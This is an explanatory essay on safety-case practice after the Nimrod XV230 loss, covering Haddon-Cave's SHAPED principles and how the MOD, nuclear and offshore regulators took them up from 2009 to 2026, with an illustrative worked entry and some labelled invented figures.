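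This defence works for facts that crews and maintainers know and care about, but not for mistakes they share, such as the belief that leaks are normal, or for hazards nobody has thought of. A poor argument can also get past any number of readers if they check each fact but not whether the facts together prove the conclusion. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) still describes practice across industries as mixed, with many more cases of ineffective use of the method than of good practice.

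Haddon-Cave's other recommendations only partly fill the gap. Crews and auditors would catch some mistakes, but his definition of a risk case does not require argument or evidence either.

### A sample entry for the No. 7 tank dry bay

A one-page entry that follows the principles well would look quite different. The version below is written as if by a team early in 2005, after the duct ruptured on XV227 and before the project team had finished its phase of the safety case. The facts about the aircraft come from the later investigations and from SPE's account of the duct, which let crews shut down engines and restart them in the air. The decision, the reviewers and the review dates are invented.

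| Line | Entry | What shapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Fuel in the starboard No. 7 tank dry bay touches the cross-feed duct and catches fire. The crew cannot reach the bay in flight. Everyone aboard could die. | Succinct; easy to understand |
| When the duct is hot | During engine starts and whenever the Supplementary Conditioning Pack is running, which can be most of the flight. The air inside reaches 470°C. | Home-grown: a flight engineer wrote this line |
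| How often fuel leaks | The fleet had about 30 coupling leaks a year in 1988. If all couplings leak equally often, one leak in 18 months is in this bay. Nobody has added up the later years. | Easy to understand |
| What protects the aircraft now | Insulation on the duct, with gaps and worn patches. There is no fire detection and no fire suppression. | Home-grown: a maintainer opened the bay and looked |
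| Recent warning | The duct ruptured on XV227 in November 2004. | Succinct |
| Decision | The risk is not ALARP. Keep the duct shut off in flight, except to restart an engine, until engineers have closed the gaps in the insulation. Then reconsider suppression. | Proportionate: the hazard could destroy the aircraft, so it gets a decision before a probability |
| Who answers for it | The project team leader, by name. Review in three months, or after any leak in the bay. | Home-grown |
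| Where to find it | Unclassified. On the crew-room computers and the maintenance line at Kinloss, with a button for corrections. | Accessible |
| Evidence | Leak records, photographs of the insulation, the XV227 report. | Document-lite |
| Who tried to disprove it | An engineer from outside the Nimrod fleet. | None of the six |
| What nobody has checked | Whether fuel can enter the bay from anywhere except the couplings. | None of the six |

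The entry would almost certainly have corrected the mistake about the duct, because a flight engineer wrote the line, and the mistake about fire detection and suppression, because a maintainer went to look. On the same visit, the maintainer should have noticed that insulation was missing from parts of the ducting, as the Military Aviation Authority reports.

It is less certain that the entry would have recorded the leak rate properly. Kinloss maintainers knew that the aircraft leaked but were used to it, and a tired sergeant might have written "occasional". The author would have had to insist on a number per year, and someone would have had to count the leaks. The entry would have made it much harder to treat the work as finished, because "not ALARP" and a review date are harder to miss on one page than "Open" is in a hazard log that nobody reads. A team leader short of money could still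 have crossed out the decision, but the crews would have been able to see that he had.

A team writing about one compartment would probably have missed the overflow during refuelling, the most likely source of the fuel on XV230. The Military Aviation Authority reports that in-service experience had already shown that the valve on the No. 1 tank could expel fuel during air-to-air refuelling, and that the fuel could run back along the outside of the fuselage and re-enter through joints and seals further aft. Somebody in the service therefore knew, but the valve is forward of the dry bay, on another tank, and the team would have had little reason to talk to that person. The team would also have been looking for things that break, whereas on this account the valve and the duct both worked as designed, and the aircraft may have been lost without any technical failure.

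Only the last line of the entry gives a reason to look for the overflow, and that line does not come from the SHAPED principles. Here the omission would not have mattered if the crews had followed the decision, because the duct in the bay would have been cold when fuel from the No. 1 tank ran into it.

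## What the Ministry of Defence accepted, rejected and wrote into its rules, 2009 to 2026

The Defence Secretary, Bob Ainsworth, answered Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations on 16 December 2009, seven weeks after the report came out, and accepted 80 of them. *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* lists each reply beside the new regulator's progress by 2012 and an audit panel's comments. It marks 16 of the accepted recommendations "Agreed in principle". Three of the 16 were about risk cases, and in each the MOD changed part of the proposal.

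The MOD rejected four of Haddon-Cave's proposals. It would not move the offices that authorise each aircraft type for service flying into the new regulator. It would not set up a single professional body for safety experts, because it preferred to work with the existing engineering institutions. It kept the job titles "Director General Change" and "Director Business Change", which Haddon-Cave called Orwellian and in which he wanted to replace "Change" with "Stability". It also kept the name "safety case".

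### The name and the definition

The MOD said it kept the name "safety case" because people across defence and civil industry used the term widely and understood it well, so "risk case" could cause confusion. It added that "the intent will be achieved without the name change".

The worry about confusion was reasonable. Many contractors work for both military and civil customers, and the MOD also expects safety cases for ships. If only the air regulator had changed the name, somebody would have had to explain the new one in every contract that covered both military aviation and other work. The claim that people understood the term is much weaker. Haddon-Cave had just described a project team, a contractor and an adviser who all treated a safety case as paperwork. Ten years later, the Military Aviation Authority conceded in *Implementation of improved Air System Safety Case Regulation* (2019)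 that people had applied the term "liberally, inconsistently and with a variety of prefixes".

The MOD also used the name "risk case" in its replies while refusing to adopt it. It promised regulation and guidance on "platform risk cases" in its answer to Recommendation 21.E.1, and mentioned risk cases in two of its replies to the Chapter 22 recommendations. Perhaps officials wrote these before anyone had decided about the name. These replies are easy to follow, which makes the danger of confusion look a little smaller.

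Ainsworth accepted Recommendation 22.6 for aircraft on the condition that the name "safety case" stayed, which committed the MOD to defining a safety case as "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP". In 2012 the regulator said that the next issue of Defence Standard 00-56 would include this definition, and the panel recorded it as "Included as part of the regulations". But the Military Aviation Authority's current *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* cites the February 2017 issue of the standard and quotes the old definition from it, with its "compelling, comprehensible and valid case". The manual gives no reason for using the old definition.

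The Military Aviation Authority's *RA 1205*, the rule on military aircraft safety cases, makes a good argument for the old definition. It holds that a simple risk assessment is not enough for a complex aircraft, because the risks accumulate and affect one another, and that a safety case lets the people responsible see them together. Haddon-Cave's definition did not require anyone to look at the risks together.

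RA 1205 keeps something close to Haddon-Cave's wording under another name, the Safety Statement. Each duty holder must sign a formal, personal declaration that every risk to life from the aircraft is both ALARP and tolerable within a clearly defined context, and must list any areas of concern. This is almost a risk case, plus the tolerability test and the context that Haddon-Cave left out. Because the Safety Statement rests on a full safety case, the duty holder is confirming the conclusion of an argument and not just entries in a register. It is probably the best version of his idea that the MOD has written down, although the rule does not credit him.

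### Who would do the work

In recommendations 22.1 and 22.3, the Nimrod Review said the MOD should slim down risk cases and produce them in-house instead of outsourcing them to industry. The MOD agreed in principle with both. It would own "the process of compiling safety cases", using the manufacturer's design evidence, mandatory incident reports, in-service fault records and information on human factors. Industry would still provide the initial design safety case.

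This partial refusal was sensible, because only the designers of a new aircraft can explain why they put a pipe where they did. A service that tried to write the first case without them would be guessing. The list of sources is also better than the one the Nimrod's analysts relied on, because it includes fault records, which in the Nimrod's case contained the rising number of fuel leaks. It was less clear that anyone would add up such faults. In 2012 the panel found that the regulator's own team had not yet been able to make full use of the information in its new reporting system because of other priorities.

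The MOD accepted without reservation Recommendation 22.4, that maintainers and operators should have a major role. The panel reported that maintainers and operators were "increasingly involved" but that this area was still evolving.

Instead of the single risk register in Recommendation 21.E.3, the MOD gave each aircraft type's duty holder a register, with common rules. Everyone assessing risk to life now had to use the same four-by-four matrix, but the panel noted that the MOD's procurement organisation, Defence Equipment and Support (DE&S), might use other matrices to match industry's and would then have to translate its estimates for the rest of defence. Translation can change an estimate's meaning, and much can depend on one word, as it did with the Nimrod's "improbable" fuel leak.

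Recommendation 22.5, which contained the SHAPED principles, led to two documents in 2011. Regulatory Notice 04/11 set out the principles of a safety case, and Regulatory Instruction 08/11 described the purpose of an aircraft's safety case. The regulator warned that military aviation might take time to adjust to them, and the panel agreed.

The panel's verdicts do not show that safety cases became shorter or better. The panel marked Recommendation 21.E.1, for a single concise case for each aircraft, as "completed" because the requirements were in regulations. It did not examine in detail whether anyone had slimmed the cases down or made them consistent. Haddon-Cave had complained that auditors looked at the process behind a safety case and neglected its content, and the panel did much the same here. It was working only two years after the regulator opened, when there may have been few rewritten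 cases to read.

### Why the regulator audits the case instead of owning it

Haddon-Cave wanted the new regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, to own every risk case. The MOD agreed "in principle" but decided that the regulator would check that the first version of each case was sound, then audit the case for as long as the aircraft flew. By 2012 the commands that operate the aircraft were managing the safety cases. The regulator audited this work and sent staff to the duty holders' safety meetings as far as it could.

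The manual explains that the MOD both creates the risk, by flying the aircraft, and regulates it. The regulator therefore has to be organisationally separate from the people who write the safety argument, so that one part of the Ministry is not "preparing the Safety argument and declaring it as acceptable". The manual also cites Haddon-Cave's own view that individual officers in the chain of command should be accountable for air safety, which is hard to reconcile with his proposal that the regulator own the cases.

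A regulator inside the ministry can be only partly separate from it. In 2012 the regulator's head reported to the MOD's most senior civil servant, who also had to consider money and operations. The panel found that the regulator had never been fully staffed and had to prioritise its work, and a duty holder complained about how long an audit report took to reach the unit concerned. Owning the safety cases would have stretched the regulator further, because it would have had to keep dozens of them current as well as judge them. Auditing needs fewer people, but an auditor with little time will tend to examine the system for producing safety cases rather than the entry for a particular bay.

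### What the audits found, and the Niteworks study

The 2011 documents did not solve the problem. The regulator audited the services and found that people did not properly understand how to develop a safety case or what to use it for, especially while the MOD was buying new aircraft. DE&S teams often still led the work and concentrated on equipment. The manual says that cases were "all too often" a store of evidence with no coherent link to the safety claim, and that this was "unfortunately consistent" with Haddon-Cave's complaint about warehouses of impenetrable paper.

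The findings suggest that the MOD had carried out the "in-house" part of the reform without gaining much of the benefit. A case led by a DE&S team is in-house because the team belongs to the MOD, but an engineer in a procurement office may know no more than a consultant about when a crew switches on the air conditioning.

The regulator hired Niteworks, a partnership of the MOD, industry and universities, to find out how safety cases fitted into buying aircraft. In October 2016 Niteworks reported that much of the incoherence came from separating equipment risks from all other risks. Project teams assessed the equipment, called the assessment a safety case and treated it as the safety case for the whole aircraft. The MOD divides a military capability into eight "lines of development": training, equipment, personnel, information, concepts and doctrine, organisation, infrastructure, and logistics.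 The equipment line had received most of the attention. A hazard that depended on both equipment and training could be missed by the assessments of each, and Niteworks found it hard to connect the equipment assessment to any argument about the whole.

The Nimrod's fire hazard combined equipment and operating risks in this way, so even a perfect assessment of each line on its own could have missed it.

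Niteworks also recommended starting the safety case much earlier, while the MOD is still choosing an aircraft. The earliest sensible point is after someone has worked out how the service will use the aircraft and searched for the hazards of that use. At that stage a safety argument can change the design. Starting when the aircraft is nearly finished would probably produce what Kelly calls an "apologetic safety case".

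The Military Aviation Authority, the regulator, accepted the recommendations and in 2019 put them into Issue 7 of RA 1205 and the first issue of the manual. The Authority described the requirement for a safety case from the concept phase onwards as one of the biggest changes. Haddon-Cave had asked for a "through-life" case, but he was writing mostly about old aircraft and said less about those not yet built.

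### The manual's advice

The manual has no template because the regulator did not want one that people could fill in "with minimal critical analysis". This avoids Kelly's trap of the routine safety case. The manual instead gives a worked example about crew competence. An author might first write "All aircrew are qualified", but this would be false on many squadrons because new arrivals still have training to finish and training units deliberately fly unqualified people. The manual replaces this with the claim that every crew member is either qualified or under instruction by a qualified instructor, which is accurate and can be proved.

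In the example, the evidence for recent practice comes from flying logbooks. An out-of-date logbook proves little, so the author also needs evidence that supervisors check the logbooks every month. In the manual's words, evidence includes "verbs as well as nouns", meaning activities as well as documents. The Nimrod fleet had the documents, in its records of leaks, but not the activities.

Authors can write the argument as text, set it out in a table or draw it. The regulator drew its own example in PowerPoint, although Haddon-Cave wanted to discourage the program's "ubiquitous" use, and says a whiteboard would have worked as well. It holds that a case built by one expert in specialised software will never be as robust as one built by a team that includes operators and maintainers. This is a version of the home-grown principle that does not depend on who employs the authors.

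The manual reprints all twelve shortcomings of safety cases that Haddon-Cave listed and summarises Kelly's seven traps. It does not mention the SHAPED principles, Haddon-Cave's six-part description of a good safety case.

### What a duty holder must do

A 2022 revision produced Issue 8 of RA 1205. The rule has three layers that are binding to different degrees, which matters for judging how much of SHAPED the MOD adopted. Regulations use "shall" and are binding. "Acceptable means of compliance" use "should" and describe the expected way to comply, though an organisation can ask to do it differently. Guidance material is advice.

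A safety case has one owner at a time. For a new aircraft, the senior responsible owner, who is accountable for the whole purchasing programme, holds it first. The duty holder takes over before the aircraft puts anyone's life at risk in service, and must show that it is both safe to operate, which is mainly about the machine, and "being operated safely", which covers crews, orders, airfields and airspace.

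He should then review the case at least once every 12 months, and when he hands over to a successor. The rule also lists twelve events that should prompt a review. Several would have applied to the Nimrod:

| Event that should prompt a review | What happened to the Nimrod |
|---|---|
| A change to the design in service | The cooling unit of about 1979 and the permanent refuelling equipment of about 1989 |
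| A change in how or where the aircraft operates | Surveillance over land in Afghanistan |
| A major incident, or a serious concern about the aircraft's condition | The duct rupture on XV227 in November 2004 |
| A possible change to the retirement date | The repeated delays to the MRA4 |

The design changes came long before any safety case existed, so a review could not have caught them at the time. The other three could have reopened the entry for the dry bay between 2004 and 2006. The retirement date is the most interesting, because an owner who must carry out a review whenever it moves would notice if they kept refusing a measure because the aircraft would soon retire. But the owner decides whether an event calls for a review, and the Nimrod's project team did not think the rupture did.

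The rule also calls for an explicit argument about riskier activities, and its guidance lists air-to-air refuelling as an example. The manual explains that a single argument for the whole aircraft can obscure the precautions a dangerous activity needs, and suggests a separate module for each. It adds that accident inquiries have repeatedly found this failing. A refuelling module is the part of the present scheme most likely to have uncovered the overflow from the Nimrod's No. 1 tank, because its author would have had to ask where fuel could go when a tank became too full.

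The 2022 revision also changed who checks the case each year (Military Aviation Authority, 2022). An independent person or organisation must assure it before the aircraft goes on the military register. After that, the duty holder does the annual assurance, mainly through a working group that he chairs. The group must affirm that the claims are correct and the evidence supports them. The rule advises duty holders to "strongly consider" another independent check if the aircraft's use changes, and the evidence remains open to outside audit.

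Suppose a safety case contains a false entry, and that each year an independent reviewer would have a 30 per cent chance of finding it and the owner's group a 10 per cent chance (these numbers are invented). After five annual reviews, the entry would have a 17 per cent chance of surviving the independent reviewer and a 59 per cent chance of surviving the group. For some other mistakes, the group would have the better chance of finding them. Flight engineers would have spotted the error about the Nimrod's duct faster than any outsider, but an outsider would have been more likely to question a belief that everyone in the room shared. An owner who has just signed a Safety Statement is also a poor choice to chair a search for reasons to withdraw it. The present rule relies on the guidance that a system is unsafe until somebody proves it safe, and on duty holders taking that guidance seriously.

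### Who writes the documents

RA 1205 requires the owner to "develop, manage and own" the safety case, but it doesn't specify who must draft it or forbid a duty holder from paying a consultant to write the report. The duty holder may appoint a manager to look after the case, but he remains answerable for it whoever writes it.

Much of the case comes from other organisations. The manufacturer supplies design evidence, and DE&S teams, airfield operators and others outside the duty holder's control may deliver parts of the argument. The duty holder must make sure that the head of each organisation understands what it must contribute to the case, and those heads must tell him about anything that might weaken their part. If the Nimrod's contractor, adviser and project team had followed such rules, they would have found it harder to rely on one another without saying so.

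Contractors can also own safety cases. When a company operates aircraft on the military register, an "accountable manager" takes the place of the duty holder. When the RAF sends an aircraft to a company for test flights after maintenance, the company owns a separate, narrower case for those flights. That case may rely heavily on the RAF's case, which may also rely on the company's maintenance. The manual calls for a clear account of what each case takes from the other, since an error in the shared evidence would weaken both.

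This arrangement does not follow Haddon-Cave's Recommendation 22.3 literally, which was to stop outsourcing, but it fits his reasons for it. A company that flies the aircraft has people who know when the duct is hot, and it has to act on what it finds. The MOD's position is closer to his later advice to remain an "intelligent customer" and not outsource the thinking. It is uncertain whether the MOD managed that. It accepted his recommendation to identify the skills it needed to deal with industry, but the 2012 panel did not establish how well the MOD's buyers were doing, and thought that finding enough qualified and experienced people would remain difficult.

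### Whether the cases became SHAPED

The evidence on practice dates from 2012 to 2019 and is mostly discouraging. It comes from the regulator and its auditors, who had no obvious reason to exaggerate the failures of a scheme they ran. Neither the 2012 review nor the manual gives the length of any safety case, before or after the reforms, or the number of crews who have read one. The rules after 2019 are better, but there are no comparable findings on whether people follow them.

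Under the rules, a report should be one concise document that points to the evidence instead of copying it. But the MOD now expects a report when officials seek approval for the outline business case, another for the full business case, more before the aircraft goes on the register, and one every year after that. An aircraft with a 30-year service life would need about 30 annual reports, each with a Safety Statement, and the services have to keep the old versions. Unless somebody compares the annual reports, they are the kind of paperwork Haddon-Cave wanted to get rid of. Comparing them is useful because a concern that appears six years in a row is hard to dismiss.

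The table below gives the status of each principle under RA 1205 Issue 8 and the manual. The Military Aviation Authority still used the term "Air System Safety Case" in *RA 1200*, the companion rule on air safety management, which it updated in June 2026.

| Principle | Where it stands | What the text asks for | What happened in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succinct | In the rule, as an expected means of compliance | One report, "clear and concise", that refers to evidence instead of reproducing it | The 2012 panel did not check in detail whether cases had shrunk |
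| Home-grown | Partly in the rule | A single accountable owner, and influence for operators and maintainers; no ban on contractors | Crews were more involved by 2012, but procurement teams often still led the work in 2019 |
| Accessible | In guidance only | An argument that the people who fly, maintain and manage the aircraft can easily reach | No findings |
| Proportionate | Partly in the rule, otherwise in guidance | No safety case for some categories of drone; elsewhere, effort that matches the use and concentrates on major hazards | No findings |
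| Easy to understand | In the rule, as an expected means of compliance | A "comprehensible" case, a word that the old definition already contained | Audits found that people poorly understood how to develop and use safety cases |
| Document-lite | In guidance only | A case centred on its argument and not on documents, although the rule calls for more reports | Many cases were still stores of evidence when the regulator wrote the manual |

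## How the nuclear and offshore industries and researchers took up the proposals, 2010 to 2026

*The Nimrod Review* did not bind anyone outside the MOD, so nuclear and offshore companies could choose which of its proposals to adopt. The nuclear industry adopted the SHAPED principles and added one of its own, while its regulator took up Haddon-Cave's list of criticisms of safety cases. Neither adopted the name "risk case", and offshore operators seem to have changed very little.

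### The P in PSHAPED

In March 2014 the Safety Case Forum published the guide *Right First Time Safety Cases*. The Forum is part of the Safety Directors' Forum (SDF), a voluntary organisation that issues guidance to the British nuclear industry. The guide adds a "P" for preparation to the front of SHAPED, making PSHAPED. SDF's *Publications* list, which has entries as late as August 2023, still shows the guide's first issue.

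Haddon-Cave's six SHAPED principles describe a safety case and the people who write it. Preparation is the work a team does before writing, such as finding out who will use the safety case and what they need from it, and comparing ways to control each hazard. The nuclear regulator, ONR, also wanted companies to prepare. Its *LC14 Safety Documentation* (2019), a guide for inspectors named after the licence condition on producing safety cases, puts a strategy and a comparison of options before the writing, and ONR wants the comparison to be a formal step.

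The order matters because the result of the ALARP test depends on what a safety measure costs at the time. Suppose a plant's operators have four minutes to close a valve by hand during a fault, and ALARP obliges the company to spend up to £150,000 on an automatic valve that would remove the risk of their being too slow. The automatic valve costs £50,000 at the drawing stage and £400,000 once the plant is running (all these figures are invented). A team that compares its options at the start has to fit the valve, but a team that starts thinking about the safety case after construction can truthfully write that the manual procedure is ALARP. ONR's June 2026 guide for inspectors lists ALARP arguments "bolted on" after the decisions among the symptoms of a bad safety case.

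Preparation also helps keep a case short, because a team that has not decided which claims matter will tend to include everything. It does less to make the case accurate, because the P in SHAPED covers both walking round the plant with an operator, which may well reveal a missing fire extinguisher, and collecting thirty years of design documents, which Haddon-Cave called archaeology.

### A safety case on a poster

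The Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, applied SHAPED to a summary of the safety case. *Safety Case on a Page*, a 2014 conference paper by Forbes, describes posters that hang on the wall of the building or process area they cover. AWE had made more than a hundred of them.

Each poster has a bow-tie diagram. The things that could go wrong are on the left, the accident is in the middle and the consequences are on the right, with the controls drawn along the lines between them. AWE chose this format after front-line workers and other staff judged it the easiest to understand. Beside the diagram there is usually a photograph of the plant, surrounded by close-ups of the main controls, with a note of what each one does. The process supervisor signs the poster, which is reissued when the supervisor changes.

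The close-ups may be the most useful part. Anyone making such a poster for the Nimrod's dry bay would have found that there was no fire suppression system to photograph. AWE reports smaller discoveries of the same kind. In one or two cases, work on a poster turned up equipment that staff knew to be important for safety but that the safety case had left out. It also turned up safeguards in the safety case that probably nobody would use in the fault concerned. This is the best published support for the idea that letting operators see the argument makes it more accurate.

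This is only AWE's own account of the feedback it received. Forbes does not count the corrections or compare areas that had posters with areas that did not. She also says that a poster replaces no part of the safety case, so AWE gave its workers something succinct and easy to understand, but the underlying documents may have been as long as before.

### Nimrod in the nuclear regulator's guidance

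ONR used the Nimrod case as a warning in its 2019 guide. It observed that the MOD appeared to have a robust process for producing safety cases, including independent assessment, but that organisational and cultural problems undermined it, above all the assumption that the aircraft was safe.

In response, ONR treated the production of a safety case as if it were itself a safety system. The author, the checker, the independent reviewer and the company's nuclear safety committee are successive barriers against a mistake, and inspectors should look for anything that could weaken all of them at once. ONR names staff shortages, programme pressure, commercial drivers and incentive schemes. A deadline, for example, hurries the author, the checker and the reviewer in the same month, so three checks may give little more protection than one. ONR compares skipping a step under pressure to defeating an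 interlock, a device that stops a machine from operating in a dangerous state.

If an independent reviewer, the company's last barrier, finds a serious fault, the company has to correct it and then ask how everyone else missed it. If ONR finds the fault first, inspectors should suspect the whole process. ONR called this approach "Right First Time". It checked the approach against the lessons of the Nimrod Review and concluded that it covered the main types of weakness. The last question on ONR's inspection checklist is whether the company has taken those lessons into account. ONR had applied the approach at a number of companies by 2019, but the guide does not report what changed there.

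The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has for years included an appendix on the Nimrod in its guides on the content of safety cases. It was in the December 2022 guidance, and ONR kept it in the much shorter replacement of June 2026. The appendix reproduces all twelve of Haddon-Cave's shortcomings and Kelly's seven traps, and ONR tells its inspectors to read the relevant chapters.

ONR's copy differs slightly from the original. Haddon-Cave wrote of the whole military regime that its safety cases "are too long, bureaucratic, and repetitive". ONR instead lists "safety cases and reports that are too long" among the shortcomings common to poor safety cases, which turns his criticism into a list of faults to look for. ONR also left out a jibe at consultants' outsized GSN charts. These are reasonable edits for an inspector's handbook, but they imply that the method's users had failed rather than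 the method itself, a question that was later disputed.

The appendix does not mention SHAPED or the risk case, but much of SHAPED is in the main text under other names. ONR's list of qualities now has nine entries, including "usable", which covers access, clear language and succinct writing. ONR's position on home-grown cases is closer to Haddon-Cave's later advice than to his recommendation. A company may use contractors if it can understand and act on their work, and the people who will use the safety case must help prepare it.

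One new quality, "implementable", has no equivalent in SHAPED. It means a reader can find in one place everything people must do to keep the claims true, such as keeping to operating limits and carrying out inspections and training. A Nimrod safety case could have been short, clear and home-grown without being implementable. For example, it could have explained that the dry bay was safe as long as the hot-air duct stayed shut off in flight, but left that condition in the middle of a paragraph where no flight engineer would see it.

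### The reset of 2025 and 2026

Sixteen years after Haddon-Cave reported, a taskforce commissioned by the Prime Minister made similar complaints about the nuclear industry. In its interim findings, published by the UK government, the taskforce said that nuclear regulation was unnecessarily complex and inconsistent, and that duplication was common. The final report, the UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), argued that neither regulators nor operators had incentives to maximise social benefits or minimise social costs. It called for a fundamental reset of how companies develop safety cases, and a return to safety cases that belong to the operator and serve its needs.

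ONR responded in June 2026 with the new guide. In *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), it said it wanted to help companies return safety cases to their original purpose, as practical documents for running the plant rather than documents produced mainly to satisfy a regulatory process. It then revised the Safety Assessment Principles, the broader standards by which inspectors judge a case. The consultation ran from 27 July to 18 September, and the final version should appear in December, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026).

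It is doubtful how much the new guide will shorten safety cases. According to its revision note, ONR cut the repetition "without any fundamental changes in the standards expected". A company that wrote 600 pages to meet those standards has no obvious reason to believe that 200 will now be enough, unless it hears that an inspector has accepted a 200-page case from another company. The guide also shows that editing for brevity can introduce errors. It contains the sentence "Safety cases are not a means to an end", but the rest of the paragraph makes clear that ONR meant they are not an end in themselves.

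ONR's one new expectation is that companies disclose where artificial intelligence (AI) was used to prepare a safety case, for example to draft text, compile arguments or carry out analysis, and make sure that the results are fit for their purpose. Software that drafts text makes long documents cheaper to produce. Haddon-Cave complained that secretaries had written some military safety cases to a standard format, and a company could now use AI to do the same.

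### Four hundred to eight hundred pages

Offshore operators heard Haddon-Cave's case for simplicity at the 2013 conference. In June 2026 about 30 senior people from the major hazard industries and their regulators met to discuss whether the nuclear taskforce's diagnosis applied to their own sectors. Hazards Forum's summary of the meeting, *Risk, Regulation and Innovation*, says that offshore safety cases are between 400 and 800 pages long and that very few of the workers they exist to protect will ever read one.

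The summary gives no source for the figure and no earlier figure for comparison, so it cannot show whether the documents have grown or shrunk since 2009. People at a meeting about excessive paperwork may also remember the longest examples, though nobody there seems to have thought that offshore safety cases were short.

TÜV Rheinland (2018), a testing and inspection company, describes a similar habit abroad in training slides that recommend the SHAPED principles. It says that companies, particularly in the Middle East, commonly put as much information as possible into the safety case, which buries the important parts. It also says that the vast majority of companies pay a consultant who does not know the company or the facility to write the document, but gives no figures for that either. According to TÜV Rheinland, some of the best safety cases contain relatively little information and refer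 readers to detailed reports. Lord Cullen recommended this approach in 2001.

### Why the documents stay long

After 25 years of similar advice, ignorance is a poor explanation for long safety cases. A better one is that each extra page is usually worth adding for the person who adds it. An author deciding whether to include a page has reason to do so if

*w* < *s* × *d*

where *w* is the cost of writing the page, *s* is the chance that somebody will object to its absence, and *d* is the cost of the delay that follows. Suppose that a page costs £400 to write and check, that leaving it out has a 1 in 500 chance of prompting a question from the regulator, and that answering the question delays the project by a week at a cost of £500,000. The expected cost of leaving the page out is £1,000, so the author includes it. If 400 pages are like this, the company spends £160,000 to avoid £400,000 of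 expected delay.

The formula does not count the effect on readers. Those 400 pages increase the reading time from 20 hours to 40, and a technician who might have corrected a mistake on page 30 never opens the document. The project's budget does not include this loss, and the company may never learn of it.

Operators' uncertainty about what regulators will accept keeps *s* high. Participants at the Hazards Forum meeting said that people increasingly read ALARP as "as low as the regulator will permit", and that different inspectors reach different conclusions when they assess the same installation at different times. An operator that cannot predict which inspector it will get has to write for all of them. The UK government's November 2025 guidance, *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT*, covers both ALARP and the "best available techniques" required by environmental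 law. Industry representatives who helped draft it told officials that they found it hard to decide when "enough evidence is enough", and that this sometimes led to demands for additional demonstration. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* explains that its principles are not, in most cases, direct legal requirements. A company that departs from one still has to persuade an inspector that it was right to do so.

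Fear of prosecution also encourages thick files. Under section 40 of the Health and Safety at Work Act, a company accused of failing to reduce a risk must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more, so its lawyers will want a written record of every measure it considered. Some operators who ask a regulator for clarity are told that only a court can settle the point, according to the Hazards Forum, so they write their safety cases for a court. A long record can count against a company, as BAE Systems' list of open hazards did when Haddon-Cave read it, but companies seldom expect this.

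People are also more easily blamed for leaving material out of a safety case than for including too much. After an accident, an inquiry can name the person who omitted the hazard, but if the hazard was described on a page nobody read, everyone who failed to read it shares the blame. Anyone who deletes a page also takes responsibility for the deletion. The Forum's participants reported little interest in revising safety cases at all, because revision reopens questions that the regulator has already settled.

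If this explanation is right, asking writers to be succinct will achieve little, because it changes none of the three quantities. Regulators could reduce *s* by agreeing in advance what they will not ask for. The Forum suggests that one line of justification should be enough for a risk low enough that everyone accepts it is ALARP. Companies could also give readers something short without deleting anything. Sellafield, the nuclear site in Cumbria, presents the support for its claims at three levels of detail for three audiences. The Low Level Waste Repository, also in Cumbria, has built digital safety cases in which a change to one system carries through to the others, which would keep links up to date. However, a regulator has to assess a fixed version, and a digital safety case keeps changing.

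These approaches follow the parts of SHAPED that concern readers but quietly drop "document-lite". That may be sensible if the technician's version is accurate, since only engineers and lawyers need to open the long file. The short version could stop matching the long one, so AWE prints the issue number of the safety case on each poster.

### Whether the method or its users failed

By 2017 Haddon-Cave had sided with the defenders of safety cases. He thought them invaluable if "properly used", but warned that, like other paper solutions, they could become a "comfort blanket". He kept his warnings about GSN, and quoted Habli and Kelly's remark that diagrams can give an argument an "illusion of truth". He also repeated all his recommendations, including renaming safety cases "risk cases", which the MOD had refused to do.

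Habli and his colleagues at York also defend the concept, and attribute most of the problems to how companies carry it out. In 2016 Mark Sujan, with Habli, Kelly and others, reached a related conclusion in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, a review of practice in six British industries. They reported the criticism that safety cases had encouraged box-ticking, but did not think hospitals should avoid them for that reason. They suggested that hospitals use safety cases to set out their risks rather than to show regulators that those risks are acceptable. This is very close to Haddon-Cave's risk case, though they did not use that name.

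There is a good argument for blaming practice rather than the method, because the analysts who wrote that the Nimrod's dry bay had fire suppression broke the method's most basic rule, which is to support claims with evidence. Other companies, such as the offshore operator that spent £6 million on missing shutdown valves, have used safety cases to find real hazards.

The weakness is in the words "properly used", because if every safety case that fails is by definition not a proper one, no accident could count against the method. A regulator also has to decide whether to require safety cases from real companies, including lazy and frightened ones. ONR accepts that a robust safety case process depends on a good safety culture. If so, the method may work best in organisations that would have been fairly safe without it, and a survey that found good safety cases in safe companies would show very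 little about which caused which.

Leveson's objection about confirmation bias is harder to classify, because she predicts that conscientious authors will go wrong too. Defenders can answer it only with evidence that conscientious authors find the hazards, and both sides agree that there isn't much. The little that Habli, Alexander and Hawkins found in 2020 came largely from interviews and success stories. Interviews can show why people like safety cases, and success stories can show that the method can find a hazard, but neither can show how often it misses one. At the Hazards Forum meeting, people repeatedly asked of safety work in general, "Does this activity make things safer?"

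### What a test would need

Counting accidents is unlikely to show whether a reform worked. Suppose that an industry has 100 installations, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a major accident in a year, and that a reform halves that chance. The industry's chance of going 20 years without a major accident would rise from 14 to 37 per cent. Someone who began with even odds that the reform worked should be only about 73 per cent sure of it after 20 years without a major accident. HSE published its interim evaluation of the offshore regulations three years after they were made. In this example, an industry that had changed nothing would have had a 74 per cent chance of going three years without a major accident.

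Nobody appears to have published a test of SHAPED itself. Nuclear companies, AWE and TÜV Rheinland adopted or recommended the principles because they sounded right and a respected inquiry had proposed them. AWE's posters come closest to a trial, but AWE introduced them at the request of its facilities, and those that ask for a safety poster probably don't have the worst problems.

A useful test could be fairly small. Researchers could take a real safety case, insert ten false statements that an operator would recognise, and write a second version that follows the six principles. Operators would get one of the two versions for an afternoon, and the researchers would count the false statements that each group reported. They would also have to count any that the shorter version left out. AWE could have learned something with much less work by counting the mistakes in its safety cases that were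 found with each of its hundred posters.

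## Safety cases and risk reports for frontier AI, 2024 to 2026

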